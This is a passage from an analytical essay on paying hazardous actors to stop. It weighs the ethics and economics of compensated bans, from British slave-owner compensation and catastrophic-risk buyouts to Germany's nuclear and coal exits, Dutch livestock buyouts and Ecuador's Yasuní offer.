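The enslaved did pay in another way. The Act freed children under six, but it forced adults into an "apprenticeship" and made them keep working for their former owners, mostly without wages, until 1838. Before then, an apprentice could buy his way out, even against the owner's will, by paying the appraised value of the labour he still owed. This was almost exactly rule four, since the victim could stop the harm by paying the person inflicting it for their officially assessed loss.

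The £20 million came from the public. The government borrowed to pay it, as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) describes. Britain had no income tax at the time and raised most of its revenue from duties on goods, so poor households helped to pay the owners. A woodcut reproduced in History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-ownership* was titled "John Bull Gulled Out Of Twenty Millions". John Bull is a cartoon figure who stands for the English public.

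Defenders of the payment reply that abolition would not have happened without it. The owners had powerful friends in Parliament, and according to History of Parliament, the compensation was meant to appease the pro-slavery lobby. The government first offered a £15 million loan, which became a £20 million gift after the owners objected. The United States ended slavery without paying most owners, but only after a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people. The £20 million was worth paying if it spared the colonies a war or freed people many years earlier.

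We can't know what would have happened without the money. The owners were already losing ground. An uprising in Jamaica had shaken the colonies in 1831 and 1832, and a reform of Parliament in 1832 had removed many of their supporters' seats. Some payment may still have been necessary. But parents who ransom a kidnapped child don't owe the kidnapper anything, even if they are right to pay. Necessity also cannot explain why Parliament gave nothing to the enslaved, since paying the owners did not prevent it from paying the enslaved too.

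The two reasons for paying lead to different payments. A ransom should be as small as will work and should stop as soon as the payer can impose a ban, whereas a debt remains due even when the creditor cannot collect it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether we would still pay an actor who could not resist. The epileptic cannot force other drivers to pay for his taxis, but his claim is no weaker for that. The slave owners would have had no claim worth £20 million without their influence in Parliament.

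### How much would be fair?

An actor with a good claim to payment may still ask for too much, since each reason for paying him supports a different sum. Suppose a feedlot owner has spent $500,000 on pens he cannot sell. He could move the business for $700,000, or close for good and lose future profits worth $1.2 million.

| Reason for paying | What the payment covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| He relied on a permit | Money he spent because of it, less wear | Up to $500,000 |
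| He should not lose by a change made for the public's benefit | The cheapest way of restoring his position, here moving | $700,000 |
| He had a right to stay, and no other site exists | Lost future profits | $1.2 million |
| The ban leaves him worse placed than people normally are | Enough to restore an ordinary livelihood | Perhaps nothing |

Rule four supports the second row if he can move and the third if he cannot. The two measures of Spur's loss in the Arizona opinion differ similarly, although the court gave no fairness-based reason for choosing between them.

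Lost profits are the hardest to justify. They depend on what the law would have required if the business had continued. If the authorities would soon have made every feedlot buy $300,000 of equipment to control flies, the owner could not have earned the full $1.2 million. A court also has to decide whether to count profits that exist only because the neighbours bear the harm. Repaying past spending avoids both problems, but it suits only an owner who could reasonably have expected to continue when he spent the money, not one who built his pens after the danger became public and merely hoped that nobody would act.

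We can't tell from these sums who should pay. Under Nozick's principle, the people who become safer should pay, whether they are ten neighbours or every road user in the country. If the actor's claim rests on a broken promise by the county, the county should pay, even if the neighbours gain most. If a developer profited by bringing people into danger, as the Arizona court thought Webb had, the neighbours may have a good reason to refuse to pay.

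### Do workers have a better claim than shareholders?

When a business closes, its workers lose wages and its shareholders lose profits. Shareholders can spread their money across 50 companies, so they lose little when one closes, and they can sell their shares if they become worried. Workers usually have one job, may have skills that only one industry wants, and may own houses that are hard to sell once the factory has gone. Shareholders also choose the directors who decide how to run the factory, and they would have kept the profits from any danger that was never discovered.

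Nozick's distinction supports the same conclusion. An investor who has to move his money to the next best company still has many profitable choices, whereas a worker who loses the only trade open to him is like the manufacturer with no other way to earn a living. But a highly paid engineer with three job offers has lost little, while a retired couple whose savings were in the company's shares may have lost almost everything. Some workers also knew about the danger and received higher wages for taking part in it.

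A ban that puts people out of work deliberately imposes a loss on them to make others safer, so the people who become safer have a duty to those workers. An ordinary competitor has no such duty, and nobody calls for special compensation when a firm dismisses people because a rival took its customers. The duty would not justify paying a worker's old wage for life, but it could justify paying it while he trains for something else.

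Rule four compensates only the actor's loss, even if stopping the activity also harms the actor's workers. Suppose a factory does $1.5 million of harm, its owners would lose $1.2 million by closing, and each of its 50 workers would lose $10,000 before finding another job. The neighbours could close it by paying the owners $1.2 million, but the workers would lose $500,000 in total and receive nothing. Closure would cause $1.7 million in losses to prevent $1.5 million of harm, so it would be inefficient as well as unfair to the workers. If the court added the workers' losses to the price and paid that part to them, the neighbours would decline to buy, and the factory would stay open.

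## Does the rule still work when the harm could never be compensated?

In the disputes discussed so far, whoever won compensation would be alive to spend it. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that no finite sum would fully compensate a man whom a project was about to kill, leaving aside anything he might pass on to his heirs, because money is no good to him once he is dead. A court can at least compensate the family after an ordinary fatal accident, but it could not do so after an accident that killed everybody, because no family or court would remain.

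The actor could not afford the damages anyway. Calabresi and Melamed noticed this weakness of liability rules in the case of thieves, who often steal because they have no money. If a thief owed only the value of what he took, the state would have to pay it for him, and he would have little reason to stop. Even a very rich company is in the same position if its work might cause a worldwide catastrophe. At $1 million a life, damages for the deaths of 8 billion people would be $8 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times the world's yearly output in 2020. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of such damages deters it no more than the threat of ordinary bankruptcy.

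The company's loss from stopping is much smaller. An accountant can estimate it, and both the people who would pay it and the shareholders who would receive it are alive. Overpaying would make the payers poorer, but they would survive. Rule four therefore looks attractive for catastrophic risks, since rule two depends on a payment that nobody could make or collect.

But this argument applies only to damages paid after the event. A government could instead charge the actor each year for the risk. If the yearly chance of killing everybody were one in 10,000, the charge would be $800 billion, and an actor that could not pay it would have to stop without compensation. Officials would have to estimate the probability to set the charge, but they would need the same estimate to know whether a buyout was worth its price.

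### When a buyout is worth its price

The ordinary efficiency test compares the harm with the actor's loss. If the harm is uncertain, the payers are buying a lower probability of it. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the actor carries on, q the probability if it accepts the money and stops, V the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C the price. The buyout is worth its price if

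(p − q) × V > C

The smallest reduction in probability that justifies the payment is therefore C divided by V. If an industry would lose $1 trillion by stopping and V is $8 quadrillion, the break-even reduction is one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.

The American judge Richard Posner made similar calculations about bioterrorism, according to Reason magazine. He put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By his figures, the spending was worthwhile if it cut the yearly probability of an attack by more than one in 500,000.

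The size of the reduction depends heavily on replacement, where other actors expand or enter after one stops. Suppose the industry's work has a 0.1% chance of killing everybody.

| Share of the risk that replacement restores | Reduction achieved (percentage points) | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | $8 trillion |
| Half | 0.05 | $4 trillion |
| 87.5 per cent | 0.0125 | $1 trillion |
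| 90 per cent | 0.01 | $800 billion |
| All | 0 | Nothing |

At a price of $1 trillion, the buyout fails the test if newcomers bring back more than 87.5 per cent of the risk. If they are less careful than the industry they replace, the payment makes a catastrophe more likely. A buyout that only delays the danger may still be worthwhile. If the work carries a risk of 0.01 percentage points a year and rivals need two years to catch up, the payers avoid $1.6 trillion of expected harm. If rivals need only one year, the payers avoid $800 billion, which is less than the price.

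Sometimes a set of buyouts passes even though each one alone would fail. Suppose five firms are each about to make the same dangerous discovery, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. Paying only one firm to stop achieves nothing. Paying all five $1 trillion each would remove $8 trillion of expected harm for $5 trillion. But if the firms could refuse, the last to sign could ask for almost $8 trillion, since the other four payments would be useless without its agreement. A compulsory price, as under rule four, prevents this holdout.

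These calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, judged that $400 billion of precautions would cut the ten-year risk of an event killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argued that, across 1,000 worlds like ours, the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) accepts that ordinary actuarial methods cannot supply such probabilities, and defends cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to consider the scale of the loss. Knowing the scale may be enough to justify cheap precautions, but it helps less with the $1 trillion buyout, which would be well worth its price if it cut the risk by 0.1 points but not if it cut it by only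 0.01.

### What passing the test leaves open

The test compares paying the actor to stop with letting it carry on. It leaves out stopping the actor without paying. If the reduction is 0.1 points and the actor's loss is $1 trillion, the two ways of stopping it compare as follows.

| Change from letting the actor carry on | Those endangered | The actor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the actor its loss | +$7 trillion | No change | +$7 trillion |
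| Ban the activity without payment | +$8 trillion | −$1 trillion | +$7 trillion |

The totals are equal because the payment only moves money between the two sides. The choice between payment and an unpaid ban depends on factors outside the formula, such as whether the actor has a fair claim, whether the government could enforce a ban, and whether payment would tempt others to start the same activity. The case for payment is stronger when the actor could easily move abroad.

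Even if the buyout passes the test, it may not be the best use of $1 trillion. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 per cent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If other precautions are available near the bottom of that range, the payers should buy those first.

The formula also has no term for why the actor is dangerous. Somebody who built a device with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody could demand $7.9 trillion to dismantle it, and the payment would satisfy the formula. If he raised the chance to one in 100, he could demand almost $80 trillion.

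Calabresi and Melamed reprinted a 1972 newspaper story about a much smaller payment of this kind. Peter Howard, an Englishman in New Guinea, had killed a member of the Jiga tribe in a car accident. The tribe threatened to kill him unless he handed over four bulls and $1,200. The police told him they could not protect him, then approved the deal. Howard valued his life at more than four bulls and $1,200, so paying was worthwhile. Those amounts would have been the same if the police could have protected him, but he would not have needed to pay. Rule four's limit on the price would stop a person from profiting by a bare threat, but that limit is separate from the test.

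### What people would pay and what they would accept

Economists measure the value of safety in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to avoid a risk, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to bear it. Willingness to pay is limited by what the person owns or can borrow, but there is no limit to what they can ask for. *The Compensating Variation Approach* attributes the gap between people's answers on the two measures to this difference, and its most extreme example is projects that cause deaths.

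People's limited ability to pay matters little when the risk is small. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life by a 1 per cent risk of death. This gives $100,000 a person, already more than the US economy produces per person in a year. A 50 per cent risk gives $5 million, which very few people could pay. The amount people would accept to bear a risk may also grow faster than the risk. Calabresi and Melamed thought that a man who asks $1,000 to bear a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a leg might want more than $1 million to sell the leg.

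*Efficiency* (2010), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, uses a bottle of water to illustrate the trouble this causes. Bill values the bottle at $10,000. Fred has only $100 to spend, but if he owned the bottle he would not sell it for less than $50,000. It is therefore efficient for whichever of them has the bottle to keep it.

Suppose a plant has a one-in-100 chance of killing all 10,000 people in a town, and its owner would lose $100 million by closing. The residents could raise $5,000 each to avoid the risk, but none would accept less than $50,000 to bear it. Under rule four they would have to cover the owner's $100 million loss but could raise only $50 million, so the plant stays open. Under rule one the owner would have to pay them $500 million to continue, so he closes. Coase's argument that the parties will reach the same result whoever holds the entitlement fails here,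 even if bargaining costs nothing. Krier and Schwab admitted in a footnote that in such cases a judge cannot choose the holder by asking who values the entitlement most.

*Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* cites a review of about 200 studies in which the median amount people would accept was more than two and a half times what they would pay, and warns that using the wrong measure can lead to seriously biased guidance. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found a smaller gap for ordinary private goods than for public goods and things people do not buy in markets. Wages for jobs with a small risk of death show no significant gap, so the size of the gap in other studies may not apply to every danger. But protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good that nobody has experience buying or selling.

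Rule four gives the actor the entitlement and makes those endangered buy it, so it uses willingness to pay, the smaller measure. This measure has the advantage of reflecting real budgets, since money spent on a buyout cannot also pay for hospitals. But it gives the most protection to those with the most money. Broome, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by what people would pay without adjusting for their wealth. The buyout calculation avoids that problem only by assuming a flat $1 million a life.

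Using willingness to accept instead would go too far the other way. If no sum can compensate someone for death, this measure makes the losses from any fatal project infinite, and a simple comparison of gains and losses would reject the project however many people it helped. In an early paper, Broome accepted the infinite figure but called the automatic rejection obviously wrong. He compared money to roses, which could not compensate anybody for a major loss, although nobody would infer that such losses are infinitely bad. He concluded that a project should go ahead if the gainers can fully compensate the losers, and do, but that failing this test does not show that a project is wrong. On this view, the $1 million is a weight for comparing uses of money, and nobody need be willing to die for that sum.

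In *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Hammitt (2015) thought the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept could hide the real issue. When a policy benefits some people and harms others, he would ask whether the benefits to the first group justify the harm to the second. A town with a dangerous plant that employs half its residents can weigh the risk against its own wages, but a town downwind bears the risk and gets nothing from the plant.

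### Who chooses and who pays

Rule four assumes that those endangered can decide together whether to buy the injunction. If the danger is worldwide, $1 trillion split among 8 billion people is $125 each. At $1 million a life, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1,000 to each person, but many could not afford $125.

A town can stop free riding by taxing everyone who benefits, but no world authority can do the same. Governments would have to agree on their shares, and each would gain from a buyout that the others paid for. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. On their cautious assumptions, it would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not buy it alone, although a coalition that split the cost should buy it.

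If no coalition formed, the danger would continue for everyone, including people in countries that had wanted to pay. A poor country of 10 million people would have a legal right to stop the activity but could not use it without paying $1 trillion. Its people would face the same chance of death as people in countries that could afford to pay but chose not to.

Counting future generations makes the choice harder still. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each and puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. That would justify spending $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the value of the world economy, to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike. If V is $150 quintillion, a $1 trillion buyout would need to cut the probability of extinction by only one in 150 million.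 Almost any actor with an even slightly dangerous business could then qualify for payment.

Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject policies based on such figures. In one of their examples, which is close to a buyout, governments pay researchers large salaries to do something other than develop technologies that pose even very small risks to humanity's survival. Together with other costly precautions, this could mean higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care. They propose that governments instead count what present citizens would pay, which they think already justifies much more spending. They estimate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans alive in 2025. Their argument gives governments a good reason not to base their budgets on $150 quintillion, but it does not settle what the living owe to people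 not yet born.

The living could make future people pay by borrowing the $1 trillion and leaving them the debt. Future people would arguably gain the most from the buyout, since without it they might never exist. But they would be repaying money given to a business that had endangered them, after an earlier generation had enjoyed its products and profits, and they would have had no vote on the price.

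Future people cannot agree to the risk either. The present generation could set up a fund to compensate its descendants for dirty rivers, but no fund could compensate people who never came to exist. If the living decide that the activity's benefits are worth a small chance of extinction, they also risk preventing future people from ever living.

### If nobody may carry on the activity

Rule four depends on the actor being entitled to continue. If nobody may put all of humanity at risk for private gain, the actor has no entitlement to sell to those endangered and no claim to lost profit. It might still recover money it spent while the law allowed the work, but otherwise the result would be an ordinary ban.

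Calabresi and Melamed gave two reasons for forbidding a harmful transaction instead of pricing it, and both can apply here. If officials cannot measure the harm in an acceptably objective way, they have to ignore it or forbid what causes it. If the price would be so high that nobody would pay it, setting up a system to assess it wastes money. An actor that had to pay in advance for endangering 8 billion people would often face such a price.

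A complete ban is harder to defend when the activity also reduces danger. A laboratory that handles a deadly virus could start a pandemic by accident, but it could also develop a vaccine that prevents one. Closing it might therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Many other useful activities carry a remote chance of disaster, so legislators would have to decide how much risk is too much. They would need the same probability estimates that make a buyout hard to judge.

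A ban also works only where somebody can enforce it. If the activity continues in a country that rejects the ban, other countries may still find it worthwhile to pay the actor to stop, and the break-even formula gives the most they should offer. But the actor could not complain of unfairness if they offered less than its lost profits.

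## What happened when governments bought out hazardous activities?

Since 1990, governments have paid to close nuclear reactors, coal-fired power stations, livestock farms and factories making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States has also bought the uranium from thousands of Russian warheads. None of these buyouts was strictly a compensated injunction, because the people in danger never chose between paying and putting up with the risk. Governments chose for them, either banning the activity and paying something towards the owner's loss or making an offer the owner could refuse.

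| Activity | Could the actor refuse? | Price | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | No | €2.4 billion | German taxpayers |
| German lignite (brown coal) power | It could negotiate the terms, but coal power was ending | €2.6 billion to RWE, up to €1.75 billion to LEAG | German taxpayers |
| German hard coal power | Yes, until an unpaid ban took effect | The owners' own bids | German taxpayers |
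| Dutch livestock farming near nature reserves | Yes | About €2.4 billion committed by October 2025 | Dutch taxpayers |
| Oil under Ecuador's Yasuní National Park | Yes | $3.6 billion asked, about $13 million received | Foreign governments and donors |
| CFC factories in developing countries | Not once their governments had accepted the treaty | $150 million to China, $82 million to India | Industrialised countries |
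| Russian warhead uranium | Yes | About $12 billion expected at the start | US electricity companies |

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided to give up nuclear power in 2002. Parliament limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate, and a reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance. Owners could transfer an allowance to a newer reactor. In December 2010 a new government increased the allowances by enough to keep the reactors running for another twelve years on average. Three months later a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactor cores at Fukushima in Japan. Parliament then cancelled the increase and, for the first time, gave every reactor a closing date.

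Nuclear subsidiaries of three large utilities and one plant operator challenged the new law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), most of it was lawful. The judges held that the ban was not an expropriation, which would have required compensation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the companies' property. Parliament had only limited how the companies could use it, and has wide freedom to set such limits on property that affects the public as strongly as a nuclear plant does.

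The court still found that the state owed the companies something for two losses. Two companies could not use up the electricity allotted to them in 2002 in their own reactors before the closing dates, and those amounts had been compensation for losing an unlimited right to operate. Some companies had also spent money on their reactors between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when they could reasonably rely on the extension. The judges required nothing for the cancelled twelve years, because the companies had done nothing to earn the extension and it had lasted too short a time for them to adapt to it. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger, but thought that Parliament could respond when an accident changed how the public saw a known danger.

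The ruling did not set an amount, and settling it took another four years. In 2018 Parliament agreed to pay up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The Federal Constitutional Court then ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the 2018 law had never entered into force and that the companies were still owed new rules. In March 2021 the government settled for about €2.43 billion. Clean Energy Wire reported that the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. It also reported that about €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could not generate. In return the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case against Germany, according to Nuclear Engineering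 International.

The German parliament ordered the reactors closed ten years before the compensation was set, so the payment did not cause the exit. The 2002 law would have closed them anyway, though later. The €2.43 billion settled the litigation and compensated for promises the state had broken. The last three reactors shut in April 2023. By then, coal and gas plants had replaced part of the lost electricity, so the phase-out removed some of the risk of a nuclear accident but increased air pollution.

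### Lignite and the price of future profits

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end all coal-fired power by 2038. RWE and LEAG owned 90 per cent of the capacity to generate power from lignite, a soft brown coal. They then signed a contract with the government that fixed a closing date for each plant. The law set their compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG.

The government had considered ordering the closures without compensation but rejected this as a stronger interference with the owners' property rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). Critics of the payment argued that the owners had no claim to compensation, citing a 2018 paper by Parliament's research service. It concluded that the state could in principle close older plants without compensation if the owners had already recovered their costs. Thirteen of RWE's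 sixteen installations had opened between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s.

RWE argued that the closure violated its property rights and that a rational government would pay to avoid the resulting claims. On that view, the contract was a legal settlement. It also resembled rule four, because the companies were bargaining with a state that could have closed the plants by law.

Under EU rules a government needs the Commission's approval to subsidise a company, so the Commission had to decide whether €2.6 billion was more than RWE would lose. It doubted Germany's first calculation, which assumed that without the law the lignite plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years. The calculation also relied on 2018 forecasts, although the price of carbon permits had risen since.

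In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation, which covered only nine installations and counted their lost profits only until the end of 2026. Those profits had a present value of €2.2 billion, with later sums reduced to what they were worth at the start. RWE would receive its €2.6 billion in instalments until 2029, so the compensation was worth €1.7 billion on the same basis. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reported that the Commission approved the payment in December 2023 after finding that the lost profits were "measurably higher" than the compensation.

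The new calculation depended heavily on electricity prices raised by the war in Ukraine. The average wholesale price of German electricity rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. For the plants that had not yet closed, Germany used prices from two weeks in October and November 2022, when traders expected electricity to stay expensive. It claimed no lost profit for the first plant, which had closed in December 2020. The figures are good evidence that RWE gave up more than it received, but they don't show that €2.6 billion was a sound estimate when Parliament wrote it into law in 2020.

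Paying RWE only for its unrecovered investment would have cost far less. RWE would have fully written off fourteen of the sixteen installations by their closing dates, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in 2030. That is a little over a fifth of what RWE received, though it excludes the extra cost of restoring the mines early.

RWE's later conduct also suggests that it expected to earn little from coal in the 2030s. In October 2022 it agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 and asked for no extra money. In return, the government let it run two older units for another 15 months, at a time of very high electricity prices. Part of the original payment may therefore have covered years when the plants would have been closed anyway or earned almost nothing.

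The Commission later approved up to €1.75 billion for LEAG, whose plants in eastern Germany will shut in stages between 2028 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*. Germany had estimated that LEAG would lose no more than this sum unless it expanded its mines into two new areas. The approved version covers the fixed costs of early closure and sets the rest by a formula for lost profits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Such a formula can reduce the cost to taxpayers if coal turns out to be unprofitable.

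### Auctions for hard coal

Hard coal plants can run on fuel imported from as far away as Australia, so the government could close them one at a time. Because the plants had many owners, it could also make the owners compete. Each owner named the sum it would accept to close, and the government accepted the lowest offers. The law provided for yearly auctions from 2020 to 2026, and from 2027 the state could order the remaining plants to close without compensation.

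An owner in this position has a reason to bid close to its real loss, because if it asks for too much, it may lose to a rival and later have to close without compensation. In the first auction, in September 2020, the government paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. That was about €66,000 per megawatt, well under the permitted maximum of €165,000. RWE's lignite deal covered about 8.8 gigawatts at nearly €300,000 per megawatt.

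The comparison is unfair to RWE in some respects, since lignite is cheaper to burn and RWE also had to close mines. But the government had not held a lignite auction because two companies owned nearly the whole industry and would hardly have competed. It had to rely instead on calculations of the kind that the Commission spent nearly three years examining.

The bids were also low because owners who offer to close a plant for little money are usually those whose plants earn little. Vattenfall, for example, won money to close a plant at Moorburg in Hamburg that had opened only five years earlier. Such plants might have closed soon without any payment, so choosing the lowest bids means paying for some closures that were already likely.

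### Dutch livestock farms

The Dutch buyouts resemble the feedlot dispute most closely. Manure gives off ammonia, which carries nitrogen on to nature reserves protected by EU law and harms plants that need poor soil. In 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court struck down the system for approving new nitrogen emissions. The ruling held up building projects as well as farms.

The first Dutch buyout scheme of that year paid pig farmers in crowded livestock areas to close, originally to reduce the smell for people living nearby and later also to reduce nitrogen. The government received 503 applications, and 277 sites closed at a cost of €378 million in subsidies, or about €1.4 million each. The scheme was voluntary, whereas Spur's neighbours in Arizona had to go to court to get its feedlot closed.

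Two much larger schemes, Lbv and Lbv-plus, opened in July 2023. Lbv is for farms that put more than a set amount of nitrogen on a nearby reserve, and Lbv-plus is for the heaviest polluters. Both pay farmers for their production rights, the tradable permits they need to keep pigs, poultry or dairy cows. They also pay for the lost value of the barns, at 100 per cent under Lbv and 120 per cent under Lbv-plus, which covers demolition as well. Officials apply standard rates instead of valuing each farm separately. Farmers give up their permits and must promise never to keep the same kind of animal again, there or anywhere else in the EU.

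The official evaluation, by van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues (2026), in *Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen*, gives the position in October 2025.

| | Lbv | Lbv-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Farm sites that could apply | 7,234 | 2,891 |
| Applications | 666 | 907 |
| Applications that officials approved | 457 | 588 |
| Farmers who had asked for the second payment, due once the animals have gone | 235 | 377 |
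| Likely share of eligible sites that will close | 3 to 6 per cent | 13 to 20 per cent |

By January 2026, the number of live applications to the Dutch LBV buyout schemes had fallen to 960, and only 51 farmers had completed every step, according to *Rapportage potentiële opbrengsten LBV-regelingen* (2026), a report by RVO, the agency that runs the schemes. The government had committed €2.37 billion to the farmers still taking part, or roughly €2.5 million each. Running the schemes added €54 million, about 2 per cent of the total.

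Many farmers withdrew because the government's offer had become too low. Prices for eggs, milk, meat and production rights had risen, which made it more attractive to continue or to sell the farm to another farmer. Others disliked the lifelong ban on keeping the same animals, or could not get their municipality's permission to use the land for something else. Advisers had told hesitant farmers to sign anyway and set aside the first payment, 20 per cent of the total, until they had decided. When a government pays fixed rates and lets people refuse, many will withdraw if their business improves.

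#### Would the farmers have stopped anyway?

Older farmers and those without a successor were more likely to join, and more than half of the participants were over 55. Advisers who had worked with more than 300 farmers said the money brought retirement forward by a few years at most for the largest group. A smaller group were years from retirement and ran modern farms, which another farmer would probably have taken over. Some farmers may have kept going longer than they had planned, because the government announced the first of the two schemes in 2020 and anyone who closed before applications opened in 2023 would have received nothing.

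Van der Werf and colleagues tested the effect of the buyouts by matching farms that could apply with farms that could not, based on ammonia emissions, income, the owner's age and whether the owner had a successor. Between 2021 and 2025, average emissions at farms eligible for Lbv-plus fell by 12 to 18 per cent more than at the matched farms, depending on how many participants finish. For Lbv, the extra fall was only 1.5 to 3.8 per cent. A third scheme, for goats, rabbits and other smaller sectors, had no measurable effect.

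In Lbv-plus, 13 to 20 per cent of eligible sites are likely to close, and emissions fell by nearly the same percentage, so most of the reduction by 2025 would probably not have happened without the money. In Lbv, only about half of the reduction seems to have depended on the money. These estimates are rough, since participating farms may not be typical and the evaluators could match only 58 per cent of the Lbv-plus sites. The estimated effects will also shrink as farmers who would have retired in 2027 or 2028 without the buyout reach those years.

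The farms still in the three schemes in January 2026 had together emitted about 3.3 kilotonnes of ammonia a year from their barns, compared with about 110 kilotonnes from Dutch agriculture as a whole. In early 2026 the government was consulting on another voluntary scheme, according to the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

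The schemes stop other Dutch farmers from replacing most of the production that is bought out. The Netherlands limits the total number of production rights, so a farmer who retires usually sells his to another, and most of the animals move to another farm. The state now keeps 30 per cent of dairy rights and 22 per cent of pig rights when farmers sell them outside the family, but in a buyout it cancels at least 95 per cent of a dairy farmer's rights and at least 80 per cent of a pig or poultry farmer's. Farmers abroad may still expand to supply the same customers.

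### Who takes over when one producer stops?

In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad showed how a buyer can limit replacement. He considered a group of countries that wants the world to burn less fossil fuel while other countries refuse to join. If the group burns less, the world price falls and the others burn more. If the group extracts less, the price rises and the others extract more. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the share of the group's reduction that outsiders undo. Most of the estimates Harstad cites lie between 5 and 25 per cent, but one that allows firms to open and close over a long period reaches 130 per cent, which would mean the policy increased emissions.

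Harstad proposes buying the right deposits. Suppose, with invented figures, that coal sells for $50 a tonne, each tonne does $20 of harm to the group, and a country outside the group has three mines of equal size.

| Foreign mine | Cost of digging a tonne | Owner's profit at $50 | Should the group buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 | $35 | No, the profit is more than the harm |
| B | $48 | $2 | Yes |
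| C, not yet open | $55 | None | Yes |

If the group only closes a mine of its own and the price rises to $60, the owner of C opens his, the world burns as much coal as before, and the group has lost its income for nothing. If it buys C first, it pays very little, because C earns nothing at $50 and only $5 a tonne at $60. When it then closes its own mine, no foreign seam is cheap enough to replace it. The group should buy B too, because each tonne left unmined loses the owner $2 and spares the group $20 of harm. This applies the efficiency test for rule four to one mine at a time.

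Harstad argues that once the group has bought every deposit worth buying, it can cut its own mining without anyone abroad expanding theirs. It then needs no taxes on imports or on its own consumers. The cheapest deposits to buy are also the ones whose owners would otherwise mine more when the price rose, so buying them saves the group money and stops foreign mining from replacing what it cuts.

Payments of this kind already existed on a small scale. Harstad describes how the American charity Conservation International and a private foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000 in 1987, in exchange for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland. Germany used auctions to identify its least profitable hard coal plants without anyone having to study them. Lignite is harder to phase out because it is cheap to dig and burn, so its owners have more to lose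 and a rising carbon price takes longer to drive them out.

Harstad's argument works best for things that people cannot make more of. A country that sells a coal seam cannot create another, but an investor can build a new factory beside one that a government has paid to close. Harstad also assumes that the buying countries have already agreed to act as a single purchaser, although he says in his first line that free riding is at the core of environmental problems.

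Europe's carbon market creates a similar difficulty. It limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, so when a coal plant closes, other companies can use its permits. Germany's coal law therefore provides for cancelling permits to match the closures. The government told the Commission that it could not give a reliable cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, partly because other companies might use the freed permits to emit more.

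### Ecuador's Yasuní offer

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon rainforest, if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years. This was half of what the government expected to earn from the oil, or about $4 a barrel. The United Nations ran the fund for these payments, and contributors would receive certificates promising a refund if a later government drilled.

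Harstad told Mongabay in *Want to stop climate change?* (2012) that his results had strengthened his belief that such projects were perhaps the ideal way to limit climate change. But by August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a per cent of the target, and Correa cancelled the offer. The state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Ecuador could only ask for money, so each government could free ride on the others. In refusing, Germany's development minister also argued that other countries with oil would demand payment for leaving theirs alone. Donors also had to consider whether other producers would sell more oil in response, the leakage in Harstad's model.

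In August 2023 about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to end the drilling. The government closed the first well a year later and said shutting the rest would take several years. If it closes them all, Ecuadorians will have given up the remaining oil at their own expense.

### Closing CFC factories under a treaty

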